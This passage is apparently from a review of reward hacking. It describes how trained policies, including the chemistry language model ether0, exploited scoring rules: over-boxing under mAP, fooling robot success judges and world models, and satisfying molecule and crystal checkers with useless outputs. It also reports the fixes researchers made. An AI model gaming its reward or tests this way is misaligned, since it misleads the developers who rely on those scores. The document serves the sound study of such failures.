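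The reward was *mean average precision* (mAP), the standard score for detectors. A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps a reference box of the same class closely enough. For each class, the program goes through the predictions from most to least confident and calculates the fraction correct so far as they cover more of the real objects. It averages these fractions, then averages the results over the classes.

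The official scoring program leaves out any class that has no reference box. This rarely matters over a whole test set, since nearly every class appears in some picture, but the reward scored one picture at a time. Suppose a prompt lists a dog, a cat and an umbrella, and the picture contains only a dog. A model that correctly boxes the dog and also boxes a cat and an umbrella that aren't there gets full marks, because the program ignores the other two classes.

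The policy learned to give boxes for everything on the list and to repeat boxes with identical coordinates. Average precision penalizes repeats little as well, since wrong predictions after the last correct one don't lower it. The outputs grew much longer during training, most of all with a simpler version of the score and no KL penalty.

Shen and colleagues multiplied the reward by a factor that falls when there are too many boxes:

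*r* = min(1, reference boxes / predicted boxes) × mAP

In the example, the model predicts three boxes for one object, so its reward drops from 1 to 0.33. The paper then compares the rewards on COCO, a set of everyday photographs scored as a whole, and on OVDEval, a harder test of detecting objects from descriptions.

| Model | COCO | OVDEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.2 | 25.5 |
| Trained on mAP | 11.8 | 21.7 |
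| Trained on mAP with the box factor | 21.1 | 31.0 |

Training on plain mAP made the model worse than it was before training, even when measured by mAP over the whole data set. This is reward hacking in a strict sense, and it happened because mAP worked for its original purpose but not for scoring single pictures. With the changed reward, the outputs stayed short, and the model began to identify which objects were present before giving any boxes.

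The factor makes the policy more cautious, which Shen and colleagues warn can slightly reduce the share of real objects it finds. In their tables, that share still rose at all three model sizes they trained, but by only one percentage point for the largest.

### Unit tests for transcribed pages

The same distinction between missing and mistaken measurements applies to models that transcribe documents. In *olmOCR 2*, Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to turn pictures of pages into text. An obvious reward, edit distance from a reference transcription, penalises harmless differences. A caption beside a paragraph can correctly come before or after it in the text, but edit distance penalises any order other than the one in the reference. It may also give partial credit to a transcription that puts the caption in the middle of the paragraph, making both unreadable.

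The team used pass-or-fail tests instead, similar to the unit tests that programmers write for code. The tests check that

- certain phrases appear
- certain other phrases, such as page headers and footers, do not appear
- sentences come in the right order
- table cells have the right neighbours
- formulas look right when a program typesets them
- the text has no long repetitions or characters from the wrong language

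The reward is the fraction of tests that a transcription passes, so four out of six gives 0.67. Two smaller rewards encourage the model to end its output properly and to begin with information about the page, such as its language.

To get reliable references for its tests, the team had Claude Sonnet 4 look at a real page and write a web page resembling it. A browser-like program turned the web page into a picture, and the tests came from the web page's source code. If Claude misread the original, the picture and the tests contained the same mistake, so the tests were still correct for that picture. The method produced 30,381 tests for 2,186 pages at about $0.12 per page.

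This training, together with averaging several trained models, raised the overall score on the team's benchmark from 78.5 to 82.4, and the score for tables from 72.9 to 84.9. The benchmark uses the same kinds of tests as the reward, though people checked its tests by hand. Poznanski and colleagues report no exploits. *DocPO* (2026) argues that the tests' pass-or-fail results give the policy a sparse signal, and proposes graded scores for text, formulas and tables.

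Later users found weaknesses in the tests. Taghadouini, Cavaillès and Aubertin (2026), in *LightOnOCR*, point out that an empty transcription gets a perfect score on the benchmark's header and footer tests, because it contains none of the forbidden phrases. It would fail the many tests for phrases that must appear, so the loophole affects that benchmark category more than the combined reward. Their model was also supposed to transcribe everything on the page, so they reversed these tests and rewarded the model for including headers and footers. They added penalties for repetition and checks for malformed formulas, and dropped the reward for page information.

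Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *TexOCR*, adapted the tests to pages written in LaTeX, a typesetting language that a program must compile into a finished document. Compared with supervised training alone, reinforcement learning raised the score for citations from 74.5 to 85.9 and the score for references to figures and tables from 74.1 to 86.8. The share of documents that compiled rose only from 44.3% to 45.2%, below the 57.4% of the general model the team started from. The reward scored single pages, but one missing brace on any page can stop a whole document from compiling. The tests measured too little of what makes a document usable, but the policy was not simply gaming them, because the text and formulas also improved.

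*OCRia-1 Technical Report* (Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of faults in such rewards. The team's reward for transcribing pages has 34 components, and they tested each one on specially written answers before training. An empty answer earned a quarter of the summed score, because components with nothing to compare returned a middling score instead of zero. It also passed a test of reading order, since a list with no items is never out of order. Some checks of counts and labels gave good scores to answers with every element in the wrong place. The team corrected all of these faults before a policy could exploit them.

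The formatting tests checked that bold and italic words were marked as such, but not that other words were left plain, so marking every line as bold or italic would have raised the score. The team added a penalty for output with more formatting than the page contains.

In one training run, the policy learned to avoid this penalty by removing all formatting. The formatting score collapsed, and the overall score fell with it. The team had rescaled each component by how much it varied within a group of outputs, a published method for balancing several rewards, and this exaggerated small penalties. For example, if one of twelve transcriptions has a formatting penalty of 0.05 and the others have none, rescaling makes that transcription 3.3 standard deviations worse than average, exactly as if its penalty had been 1.

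This would have happened even if every component had measured its property correctly, because the fault was in how the training algorithm combined their scores. For the final model, Rangapur and colleagues set the weights by hand and reduced the weight of any group of components whose scores had stopped varying.

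## Training runs scored by learned classifiers and learned simulators

It is hard to write a rule that determines from a camera image whether a robot has folded a towel. Developers therefore train a classifier on example images of finished and unfinished tasks and use its output as the reward. Some also train a network to simulate the robot's surroundings, so that they can train the policy without moving a real arm.

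Learned classifiers and learned simulators are both trained on examples, and a policy trained against them can reach states that those examples did not cover. Models that judge written answers have the same weakness. The judges in Gupta and Joshi's survey that approved a single colon as an answer had presumably seen few such answers in training.

### Negative examples from the policy itself

A success classifier also needs examples of failure. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) compared two sources of these examples in simulation, with a user supplying examples of the goal state in both cases. In the first, the failures came from a policy moving at random, and the classifier then stayed fixed. In the second, the researchers kept retraining the classifier during the run, using the policy's latest states as failures. If the policy found a state that the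 classifier wrongly accepted, that state joined the failure examples and its score fell.

The states where a policy truly succeeds are then labelled as failures, but they also appear among the user's examples. If these states appear equally often under both labels, the classifier's best output for them is about one half, still well above its output for states that only the policy produces.

The team measured each policy's final distance from the goal, a measure that did not depend on the classifier. For comparison, they trained other policies on a true signal that was 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere.

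| Task | Fixed classifier | Retrained classifier | True signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move through a maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Walk to a point (four-legged robot) | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Push an object to a point (robot arm) | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The walking robot started 3 metres from its goal, so it made almost no progress under the fixed classifier. Training with the retrained classifier gave better results on all three tasks, and on two of them it also outperformed training with the true signal. The true signal gives a policy no guidance until it reaches the goal, whereas a classifier's score can rise on the way there. Some of the benefit of retraining may therefore come from better guidance. Fu and colleagues warn that a policy can exploit a fixed classifier, but they describe no particular exploit in these runs.

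### Vision-language models as judges

Newer judges need no examples of the particular task. A developer gives a vision-language model a video of the robot and an instruction such as "open the drawer", then asks how far the robot got.

These models make obvious mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics. It gave full marks to a video that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel instead of lying on it, and only 2 out of 5 to a video in which the robot had opened the drawer as asked. *VLAW* (2026) found that a smaller model accepted too many failed attempts when it answered only yes or no. Counting an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 cut false acceptances considerably, but failed attempts that score above the threshold still pass.

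Such mistakes can ruin a policy in training. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a simulated assembly task in which a vision-language model supplied the reward. The reward rose during training, but the simulator's record showed that the policy never completed the task.

*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) made the broadest comparison between a model's estimates of progress and true outcomes. Robots started with random movements on 40 tasks, most of them simulated, and the model's estimates were the only reward. Policies reached a success rate of at least 50% on 7 tasks with GPT-5 as the judge and on 5 with Gemini. In most of the failures, the judge's progress estimates were high while true success stayed near zero.

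The team also reviewed 100 attempts by hand. The most common error was reporting a success that had not happened, which accounted for 42% of failures with GPT-5 as the judge and 38% with Gemini 3 Pro. The judges mistook an object hidden from view for a lifted one, or a gripper near an object for a grasp. One of the two cameras was on the robot's wrist, so the policy partly controlled the judge's view. This resembles the case of the robot hand that people thought was grasping a ball, except that here the error began with a model rather than a person.

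Policies trained with Schroeder and colleagues' own judge, SOLE-R1, succeeded on 24 of the 40 tasks. The judge's training videos included many failures, which the team made by inserting random actions into successful demonstrations. When the team trained it without these failures, using only successful videos with some segments reversed, policies exploited it more often. This supports Fu and colleagues' remedy, although the failures came from random actions and not from the policy being trained. When the full SOLE-R1 failed, it was usually because it missed real progress, which left the policy with too little reward to learn from. SOLE-R1's developers ran the comparison themselves, and newer models have since replaced both rivals.

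### When success and failure rise together

Rising true success does not prove that a judge is safe. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. In some runs, the reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates from eight video frames whether a robot has completed the instructed task. Other runs used a similar model, RoboReward-8B, or the simulator's record of whether the right drawer had opened. That record was also the measure of true success.

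| Reward | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% |

Both learned judges improved the policy's performance on the task but made it much more likely to open the wrong drawer. The team then ran the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each reward. The arm opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the simulator's record.

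An ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem. Among attempts by the untrained policy, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But most of those failures achieved very little, and only about a sixth involved the wrong drawer. When the failure was a wrong-drawer attempt, the success scored higher just 54% of the time, a selection error of 0.46. Robometer's published training recipe ends an attempt once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In a related set of runs, 89% of wrong-drawer attempts passed this threshold, compared with only 73% of real successes.

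The growth rule from the theory section explains why both outcomes spread. Before training, successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer attempts 0.61 and all other failures about 0.18. Applying the rule twice, a number of steps chosen to match the amount of training, raises successes from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer attempts from 14% to 23%, close to the measured 27% and 25%. A failure can therefore spread even if it scores below success, as long as it outscores the attempts it can replace.

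Luo and colleagues used this rule to make predictions before training. In a second task, the arm had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a decoy cube. The untrained policy chose a cube by its position, so the right and wrong stacks competed directly. Robometer scored near-red cubes higher when they came from one of the two positions, whether the cube was the target or the decoy. The team predicted problems in only one of three arrangements, where the decoy was in the favoured position. Training raised the rate of wrong stacks in that arrangement from 20% to 69% and eliminated them in the other two.

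To confirm the cause, the team changed the videos given to Robometer. After each attempt, the simulator returned every object that the instruction did not name to its original place and re-rendered the video. Wrong-drawer attempts then looked as if they had achieved nothing, and training hardly made them more frequent. Re-rendering the video without moving anything back did not help.

Stronger optimisation can reduce true success. In some smaller experiments, the policy could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that determined its movements. GRPO training made it concentrate on the highest-scoring patterns, which mostly opened the wrong drawer, so it succeeded less often.

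### Monsters that never fire

A learned simulator, or *world model*, is a network that predicts the result of each action. Like a hand-written simulator, it can distort the reward even when the scoring rule is correct, but its errors come from gaps in its training data.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a policy inside a learned model of a scene from the video game Doom. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the player moves left or right to avoid them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

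Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played with random moves. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. An evolutionary search then trained a small controller entirely within these predictions, which the paper calls a dream.

In early experiments, the controller sometimes moved in a way that kept the simulated monsters from firing a single shot. If a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear, although no rule in the real game makes fireballs disappear like this. The controller also received the predictor's internal memory as an input, which made the predictor easier to manipulate. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's internal state.

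To fix this, the team made the learned simulator less predictable. The predictor assigns probabilities to several possible next frames, and a setting called the temperature controls how randomly it picks one. The team trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Score in the dream | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
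| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller survived for almost the entire dream but did slightly worse in the real game than random moves, which scored 210. At a temperature of 1.15, its dream score was less than half as high, but its score in the real game was the best of the five temperatures.

At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters never fired whatever the controller did, because the predictor could not switch to a future in which a fireball forms. Nearly any controller would have scored well and had no reason to learn to dodge, so this result is not really an exploit that the controller discovered. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence that a search can find and use a world model's errors. More randomness makes such tricks unreliable, but too much makes the dream too hard to learn from, as happened at 1.30.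 The dream score fell steadily as the temperature rose, so finding the best setting required testing controllers in the real game.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that this weakness is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. An imperfect world model will rank some policy above another that does better in reality. Skalse and colleagues showed that a safe proxy is guaranteed for finite sets of policies, but there is no equivalent guarantee for world models.

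### A collapse that the dream did not show

Ha and Schmidhuber's world model was small and learned only from random play. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) built one for a much larger game, in which two teams of five heroes fight to destroy each other's towers and base. Kieto trained the policy only in this world model and tested it in the real game after every update.

In two runs, the policy repeatedly reached about 30 wins in 60 real games and then fell to between 0 and 8 within four to six updates. In the slower run, the dream reward had a correlation of only 0.23 with real wins, and nothing else Kieto measured inside the dream correlated much more strongly. As its wins fell, the policy also killed and lost fewer heroes in the real game. It was learning to avoid fights, because the dream penalised deaths and gave too much reward for safely collecting experience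 points.

The world model had looked accurate on the games used to train it. On the policy's own games, the earliest version predicted 1.79 times as many fallen towers as actually fell. After Kieto retrained it on the policy's recent games, the ratio was 1.16. Kieto then froze an old and a retrained world model and trained the same starting policy in each, with two runs per model. The policies won 49% of real games after training in the old model and 58% after training in the retrained one.

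A KL penalty that kept the policy close to the version with the best record in real games, rather than to the starting model, also helped. That reference version changed only after a new version had clearly won more real games. With both measures and no penalty for deaths, the policy eventually won 70% of its games from one side of the map. It won none from the other side, where the game's built-in opponent cannot beat itself either. The main runs were not repeated, so the size of the total gain is uncertain.

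### Robot policies trained in generated video

For robots, the world model is often a video generator that predicts camera frames from the robot's actions. A second network may judge whether the generated video shows a success. If the video shows something that would not happen in reality, this network can judge the video correctly and still give a false reward.

*DreamTrue* (2026) measures this error for fixed policies that had not trained against the world model. Four policies supplied action sequences for three tasks with two-armed robots, each in an easy and a hard version. People judged the generated videos, and a physics simulator gave the true outcomes. The baseline model often showed a completed task after a failed grasp. On the line fitted to its results, a true success rate of 10% corresponds to an apparent rate of about 18%. Its success rates were wrong by an average of 12.9 percentage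 points, compared with 7.1 for the improved model. Training against the world model could make such errors larger, because it favours actions that produce imagined successes. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) reports that video models follow actions least accurately in failures that come close to success.

In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show a generated video of a successful grasp beside the real attempt, which fails. They reduced such errors by building a more stable video model, starting many imagined attempts near the difficult moments so that errors had less time to build up, and retraining the model once on attempts by the improved policy. They then tested the policies on two real robots, with 90 trials per robot.

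| Training | Franka arm | AgileX arm |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations only | 46 of 90 | 14 of 90 |
| Plus an earlier method of training in generated video | 58 of 90 | 17 of 90 |
| Plus Jiang and colleagues' method | 72 of 90 | 26 of 90 |

The earlier method made the policies somewhat better, so errors in a world model don't always ruin training. The new method improved them more, but it also used a different video model, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from preventing exploits. Jiang and colleagues tested real success directly, which matters more than how realistic the videos look.

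In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for exploits. They trained policies until the policies exploited errors in the world model or the learned reward, ran them on the real robot, and added the recordings to the training data. They did this seven times for a humanoid that had to lift a box by its handle, and the recordings made up 4.4 of the 20.9 hours of data. This applies Fu and colleagues' idea to a simulator, but each round requires running a policy that has learned to act on false predictions on real hardware. The paper does not describe the individual exploits.

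### Speech scored by a speech recogniser

Speech synthesis has an automated checker that resembles the OCR rewards for written signs. A speech recogniser transcribes the generated audio, and a program counts the character errors in the transcript. *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (2025) turns the error rate *c* into a score

*U* = 1 − tanh(τ*c*)

which is 1 for a perfect transcript and approaches 0 as errors increase. The constant τ sets how fast it falls. The reward combines this score with one for how probable the generated sounds are, using a weighted harmonic mean that stays low if either score is low. With scores of 0.1 for the transcript and 1 for probability, the reward is 0.16, whereas an ordinary weighted average would give 0.46.

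A transcript does not record rhythm, stress or intonation, so flat speech with the right words can get a perfect accuracy score. In Japanese, a transcript can also miss a wrong pronunciation. The word 市場 is pronounced *shijō* when it means a financial market and *ichiba* when it means a street market. A speech recogniser that outputs ordinary Japanese text can produce the same characters for both, in which case the mistake doesn't lower the score. *Pronunciation-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Japanese Text-to-Speech with Kana-Domain ASR Rewards* (2026) instead uses a recogniser that outputs kana, the characters that represent sounds, and compares its output with the intended pronunciation. The resulting score reflects pronunciation but still doesn't measure intonation.

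Speech models can also learn more obvious exploits. *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets* (2025) reports that reward training led a model to cut its speech off early. The team made this less common by starting with a weaker preference for high rewards and adjusting the learning rate during training.

In at least one case, a speech recogniser worked well as a reward. *Optimising Neural Speech Codecs for 300bps Communication using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a system that compresses speech to 300 bits per second and reconstructs it. Using any one of three recognisers as the reward lowered the word error rate from 4.64% to between 3.52% and 3.59%. Separate automated measures of intelligibility, sound quality and similarity to the original speaker changed little or not at all. The near-identical results suggest that the system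 did not merely learn the quirks of one recogniser, although all three could share some weaknesses.

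## Training runs scored by chemistry and materials software

Finding out whether a new drug or crystal works requires making and measuring it, which can take months. A trained generator can propose many thousands of candidates in that time, so developers score them with software that combines chemical rules, databases of known substances and learned predictors. Two teams recorded how their generators exploited such checkers, how the teams patched the checkers, and what the generators did next.

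### Predicted properties in drug design

This problem appeared in drug design before it appeared in language models. In 2019, Renz and colleagues split measurements of which molecules act on a protein in half and trained a classifier on each half. They optimised molecules against one classifier and used the other as a control. The first classifier's scores rose well above the control's, as one would expect if the optimisation was exploiting quirks specific to the first classifier.

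Langevin and colleagues argued in 2022 that the gap arose because the classifiers disagreed about ordinary molecules even before any optimisation. With better classifiers, the optimised molecules scored well on both. A gap between a checker and a control is therefore evidence of an exploit only if it is wider than the gap for ordinary molecules with equally high scores.

A docking program tries different positions for a molecule in a protein's pocket and estimates how strongly the two would bind. Its score adds up many small contacts, so larger molecules tend to score better even if they bind no better in reality. A generator rewarded only for its docking score can raise it by adding atoms, so developers often limit molecule size or correct the score for it.

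In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) rewarded a language model for editing molecules to increase their water solubility, as estimated by a learned predictor. Early versions of the language model inserted hydrazines, groups with two linked nitrogen atoms. These may have made the molecules more soluble, but hydrazines are reactive and often toxic, so chemists avoid them in drugs.

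### Molecules that match the formula

The language model ether0 has 24 billion parameters and comes from FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco. The team trained it with GRPO on 640,730 problems, although the conference abstract of *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* gives 577,790. The model writes molecules in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a line of text (ethanol is CCO). The checks on its answers depend on the task.

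| Task | What earns the reward |
|---|---|
| Predict a reaction's product | The answer is the recorded product |
| Propose a molecule with a given formula | The atom counts match and the molecule is plausible |
| Make a molecule more or less soluble | A learned model predicts the required change, and the molecule is plausible and meets any limits on how much may change |
| Propose a one-step synthesis | Every ingredient is for sale, and a learned model predicts the target as the product |
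| Pick the molecule with a certain property | The chosen option is the right one |

The first and last tasks each have a single right answer taken from experiments, which makes them hard to exploit. Exploits appeared in the other three, which accept any answer that passes.

In Latent Space's podcast interview *Automating Science*, Andrew White, one of ether0's developers, says the model first exploited a check on atom counts. When a formula called for several nitrogen atoms, the model put six of them in a row. The counts were right, but such chains tend to break up explosively into nitrogen gas, and White considered them impossible. A paper in *Nature* then showed that six-nitrogen compounds can exist under extreme conditions, so a rule treating them as impossible would have been slightly wrong, even though the model's answers were still useless to a chemist.

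Narayanan and colleagues report the same exploit with oxygen. The model reached the required number of oxygen atoms by inserting peroxides, in which two oxygen atoms are bonded to each other. The team tried to exclude implausible molecules with hand-written rules, learned models and an established score for how drug-like a molecule is, but the model being trained found ways around these checks.

The check that the team kept tests whether chemists have made all of a molecule's parts before, rather than trying to list what is wrong with it. The team collected molecules that somebody had evidently synthesised, for example because a database contained test results for them. A program then listed every ring in these molecules and every atom's neighbourhood, meaning the atom and everything up to two bonds away. A proposed molecule passes only if all its rings and neighbourhoods are on these lists.

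In a chain of six nitrogens, the third atom's neighbourhood includes the first five. The molecule fails unless some known compound has five nitrogens in a row in the same arrangement. The check doesn't need a rule about nitrogen, and it works the same way for strange arrangements that nobody has thought of.

The team stored the lists in *Bloom filters*, which save memory by not keeping the entries themselves. To add an entry, a program computes several positions in a long row of bits and sets those bits to 1. To look something up, it computes the positions again and checks that all the bits are 1. Everything on the list passes, but so do a few things that are not on it. With *m* bits, *n* entries and *k* positions per entry, the chance of wrongly passing is about

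(1 − *e*^(−*kn*/*m*))^*k*

With ten bits and seven positions per entry, an unknown fragment has a 0.8% chance of wrongly passing. A fragment that wrongly passes once will pass every time, so a policy can learn to use the error. However, a molecule with two different unknown fragments passes only if both wrongly pass, which happens about once in 15,000 cases.

False rejections are a bigger problem. The check, which Narayanan and colleagues call conservative, rejects any molecule with a new kind of ring, even if the molecule is good. During training, it rejected many answers on the formula task and on a task of completing partial molecules.

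It also lets through anything that chemists have made but would rather avoid, including peroxides, hydrazines and nitro groups (a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygens). Nitro groups remained over-represented in ether0's answers even with the check. In response, the team listed unwanted features, including these three groups and long carbon chains. For four kinds of task, including the formula and solubility tasks, they removed answers with these features from the examples used to merge several specialised models into one. Too few molecule-completion answers were free of these features for this to work. For the last 50 of 434 steps in the final run, the team gave correct answers without the listed features a bonus as large as the ordinary reward.

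### Reactions that achieve nothing

Training on the synthesis task also produced exploits. *links for july*, a reader's notes on an essay by White, quotes a prompt for a "commercially feasible one-step route" to a small molecule. The reward was meant to favour real reactions between ingredients that a laboratory can buy.

According to White, the model began adding nitrogen gas to its proposals. Nitrogen is easy to buy and takes no part in most reactions. This suggests that an early version of the check gave credit for including something purchasable without requiring everything else to be purchasable.

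Next, the model used acid–base chemistry, which can move a single hydrogen atom from one molecule to another. The target in the quoted prompt is an amine, a type of molecule that forms a salt with hydrochloric acid. A route could therefore start from the salt and add a base to release the amine. An accurate predictor would confirm that this reaction works, but the route doesn't help because a chemist who has the salt has practically finished already.

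In an essay about the team's many defences, White (2025) says he ended up "building a ridiculous catalog of purchasable compounds in a Bloom filter". The final version requires every ingredient to be in this catalogue. That rules out the nitrogen trick, because adding a purchasable gas no longer makes up for an ingredient that nobody sells. It probably also limits the acid–base trick, because the team generated its targets by combining purchasable molecules on a computer, and few suppliers would stock salts of the resulting molecules.

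The other half of the check is the Molecular Transformer, a learned model that predicts a reaction's product. On the team's test reactions, it predicted the recorded product 64.1% of the time, while ether0 reached 70%. ether0 had thus become better at predicting reactions than the model that scored its syntheses. False acceptances may be much rarer than these figures suggest, because a wrong prediction produces a false reward only if it happens to match the target, and the targets came from well-known types of reaction. But training reinforces the syntheses that are falsely accepted.

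### Energy above the hull

In *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a crystal generator, OMatG, to propose new crystals that would not decompose into other substances. OMatG produces a crystal by arranging atoms in a repeating box and choosing an element for each one.

The standard measure of this is the *energy above the convex hull*. Take two elements, A and B, and set the energy of each pure element to zero. Suppose the only known compound is AB, which contains equal numbers of both atoms and has an energy of −1.0 electronvolts (eV) per atom. Now a generator proposes A₃B, at −0.4 eV per atom. Four atoms of A₃B could instead form two atoms' worth of AB and two atoms of pure A, with an average energy of

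(2 × −1.0 + 2 × 0) / 4 = −0.5 eV per atom

The proposed crystal's energy is 0.1 eV per atom above that of this mixture, so it could release energy by separating into it. The hull is the lowest energy that any mixture of known substances can reach at each composition. A crystal on the hull is stable, and materials scientists call one slightly above it metastable because it may still last a long time.

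The measure depends on knowing the competing materials. If AB were missing from the database, the lowest-energy known alternative would be the pure elements, with an energy of zero. A₃B would then appear to be 0.4 eV per atom below the hull and look like a major discovery, even though its calculated energy would be correct and unchanged.

Prakash and colleagues estimated energies with UMA, a learned model of the forces between atoms. The program let the atoms settle into a nearby arrangement with lower energy, then compared the result with a database of known crystals. The final results came from LeMat-GenBench, a public benchmark that counts how many of 2,500 generated structures are metastable (at most 0.1 eV per atom above the hull), unique and novel.

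### Five rewards and five exploits

The team's first reward favoured structures whose atoms hardly moved while settling, and did not use the hull. The policy produced structures whose atoms hardly moved but whose energies were implausible, because the distance atoms move is a poor indicator of energy.

The second reward was for low formation energy, the energy of a compound relative to its pure elements. Within 350 training iterations, the share of structures containing fluorine rose from 14% to 91%, and the share containing the rare metal ytterbium rose from 1% to 73%. Fluorine binds strongly, so the typical formation energy fell to a very low −2.31 eV per atom. But other fluorine compounds bind more strongly still, and the typical structure was 1.08 eV per atom above the hull, the worst result of the runs compared. As in the A₃B case, the typical structure had less energy than its elements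 but more than competing compounds.

The team then rewarded structures for being low relative to the hull, with no limit on how far below it they could score. The policy moved to a narrow family of lithium–oxygen compounds that UMA placed far below the hull. Errors in the energy model and a lack of known competitors had made them look good. In response, the team capped the reward at the hull:

stability reward = −min(max(*E*, 0), 1)

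Here *E* is the energy above the hull in eV per atom. Any material on or below the hull now gets the best possible score, zero, so a material with an impossibly low energy scores no better than a stable one.

The policy no longer gained from enormous errors, but it still gained from hulls with few known competitors, where reaching zero is easy. It drifted towards simple compounds of oxygen or fluorine, and the share of structures with fluorine rose from 11% to 59%. In a separate test with a KL penalty on the choice of elements, the share with fluorine still rose from 12% to 60%. The team tried only a coefficient of 0.005 in that comparison, so a stronger penalty might have done better.

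The exploit stopped when the checker gave no reward for sets of elements with fewer than 12 substances on or very near the hull in the database. With this rule, the fluorine share fell from 12% to 7%, and the typical structure had about 32 known competitors, compared with 3 without the rule.

Abstention led to the next exploit. The team set the advantage of an abstained structure to zero and left it out of the group's average. If three structures score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and the checker abstains on a fourth, their advantages are +1.22, 0, −1.22 and 0. The fourth structure is therefore treated as well as an average one and better than a poor one. Over the run, the share of structures on which the checker abstained rose from 19% to 58%.

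Almost all of the increase came from crystals of a single element. Magnesium, for instance, normally crystallises in one packing of atoms, and the policy proposed another. The new packing has nearly the same energy as the known one and matches nothing in the database, so the benchmark counted it as metastable, unique and novel. Such structures give chemists no new compounds, since they only rearrange known metals on a computer, but they made up 53.5% of the run's counted discoveries.

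Finally, the team gave every single-element structure the lowest basic reward, −1. The table compares this safeguard with a broader one that gave −1 to every structure with too few known competitors.

| Training | Counted discoveries, out of 2,500 | Single elements | Compounds | Share with few known competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 336 (13.4%) | 7 | 329 | 21.7% |
| Abstention only | 939 (37.6%) | 502 | 437 | 63.4% |
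| Penalty for few competitors | 841 (33.6%) | 1 | 840 | 3.6% |
| Abstention and penalty for single elements | 1,138 (45.5%) | 4 | 1,134 | 23.5% |

With the final guard, single elements made up 0.4% of the counted discoveries.

Training caused this exploit rather than merely preserving a tendency already present in the starting model. The team repeated the training with an earlier version of the reward, which lacked the guard, on a generator pretrained on a database about twenty times larger. Before training, that generator produced one single-element structure per 1,000, and none counted as a discovery under the benchmark's criteria. After training, 104 per 1,000 did. Increasing the group size from 16 to 32 structures, with the same total number of samples, made the problem worse, raising the count on the original model from 253 to 307 per 1,000.

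Whether a reward is exploitable also depends on the generator. Chemeleon2 is another crystal generator trained by reinforcement learning, and its reward does not depend on how many elements a structure contains. Single elements make up only 1% of its counted discoveries, because a fixed component of the system turns its internal representation into atoms and rarely produces such crystals. When Prakash and colleagues used Chemeleon2's reward to train OMatG, which chooses elements directly, the share was 4.1% or 7.5%, depending on whether the atoms settled before scoring. A checker may therefore have a good record on one system because that system's limits prevented it from exploiting the checker.

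### How real the gains are

The benchmark that showed the rise from 13.4% to 45.5% resembles the reward. Both favour novelty and uniqueness, and both use UMA, though the benchmark combines it with two other energy models. To measure part of this overlap, Prakash and colleagues removed the reward for novelty and uniqueness. The score still reached 39.3%, so about four fifths of the gain did not depend on rewarding those two qualities directly.

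The team checked the energies independently with density functional theory (DFT), a much slower method that calculates energies from quantum mechanics. Among structures with enough known competitors, DFT and UMA agreed in 63 of 67 cases about whether the structure was within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull. These cases came from several runs, and for the final model alone the two methods agreed in 20 of 22. The average difference was 0.016 eV per atom, small compared with the threshold. One agreement was lucky, since UMA put a cobalt–holmium crystal at 0.101 eV per atom and DFT put it at 0.283, far apart but both above the limit.

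The agreement with DFT shows that the policy did not succeed mainly by exploiting errors in UMA, but it doesn't show that anyone could make the crystals, because DFT is also a calculation. In the Latent Space interview, White calls DFT overrated, partly because real catalysts contain impurities and boundaries between crystal grains that are too complicated for it.

DFT cannot make up for missing competitors either. It agreed with UMA on 19 of 21 structures from poorly referenced hulls, but the DFT database lacks the same substances. In the example above, an exact energy for A₃B would not have shown that AB existed. Prakash and colleagues treat such structures as candidates, whose status someone could settle by working out the missing competitors.

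Leaving these candidates out lowers the final yield to about 871 structures (35%), which is still more than three times the yield before training, about 263 (11%). The gap between the two repairs also narrows. The penalty for few competitors produced 297 fewer counted discoveries than the final reward, but only about 60 fewer on well-referenced hulls. Each repair was run only once in this comparison, so a difference of 60 may not mean much.

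Other figures in the paper are less encouraging. After training, the share of structures that passed the benchmark's basic validity checks fell from 94.1% to 69.8%, and the number of unique and novel structures that were fully stable, not just metastable, went from 8 to 7. The reward may explain this, because moving a crystal from 0.05 eV per atom above the hull down to the hull adds only 0.05 points, whereas being both novel and unique adds a full point. The policy became much better at proposing new crystals that are nearly stable, which the benchmark counts, but no better at finding fully stable ones.

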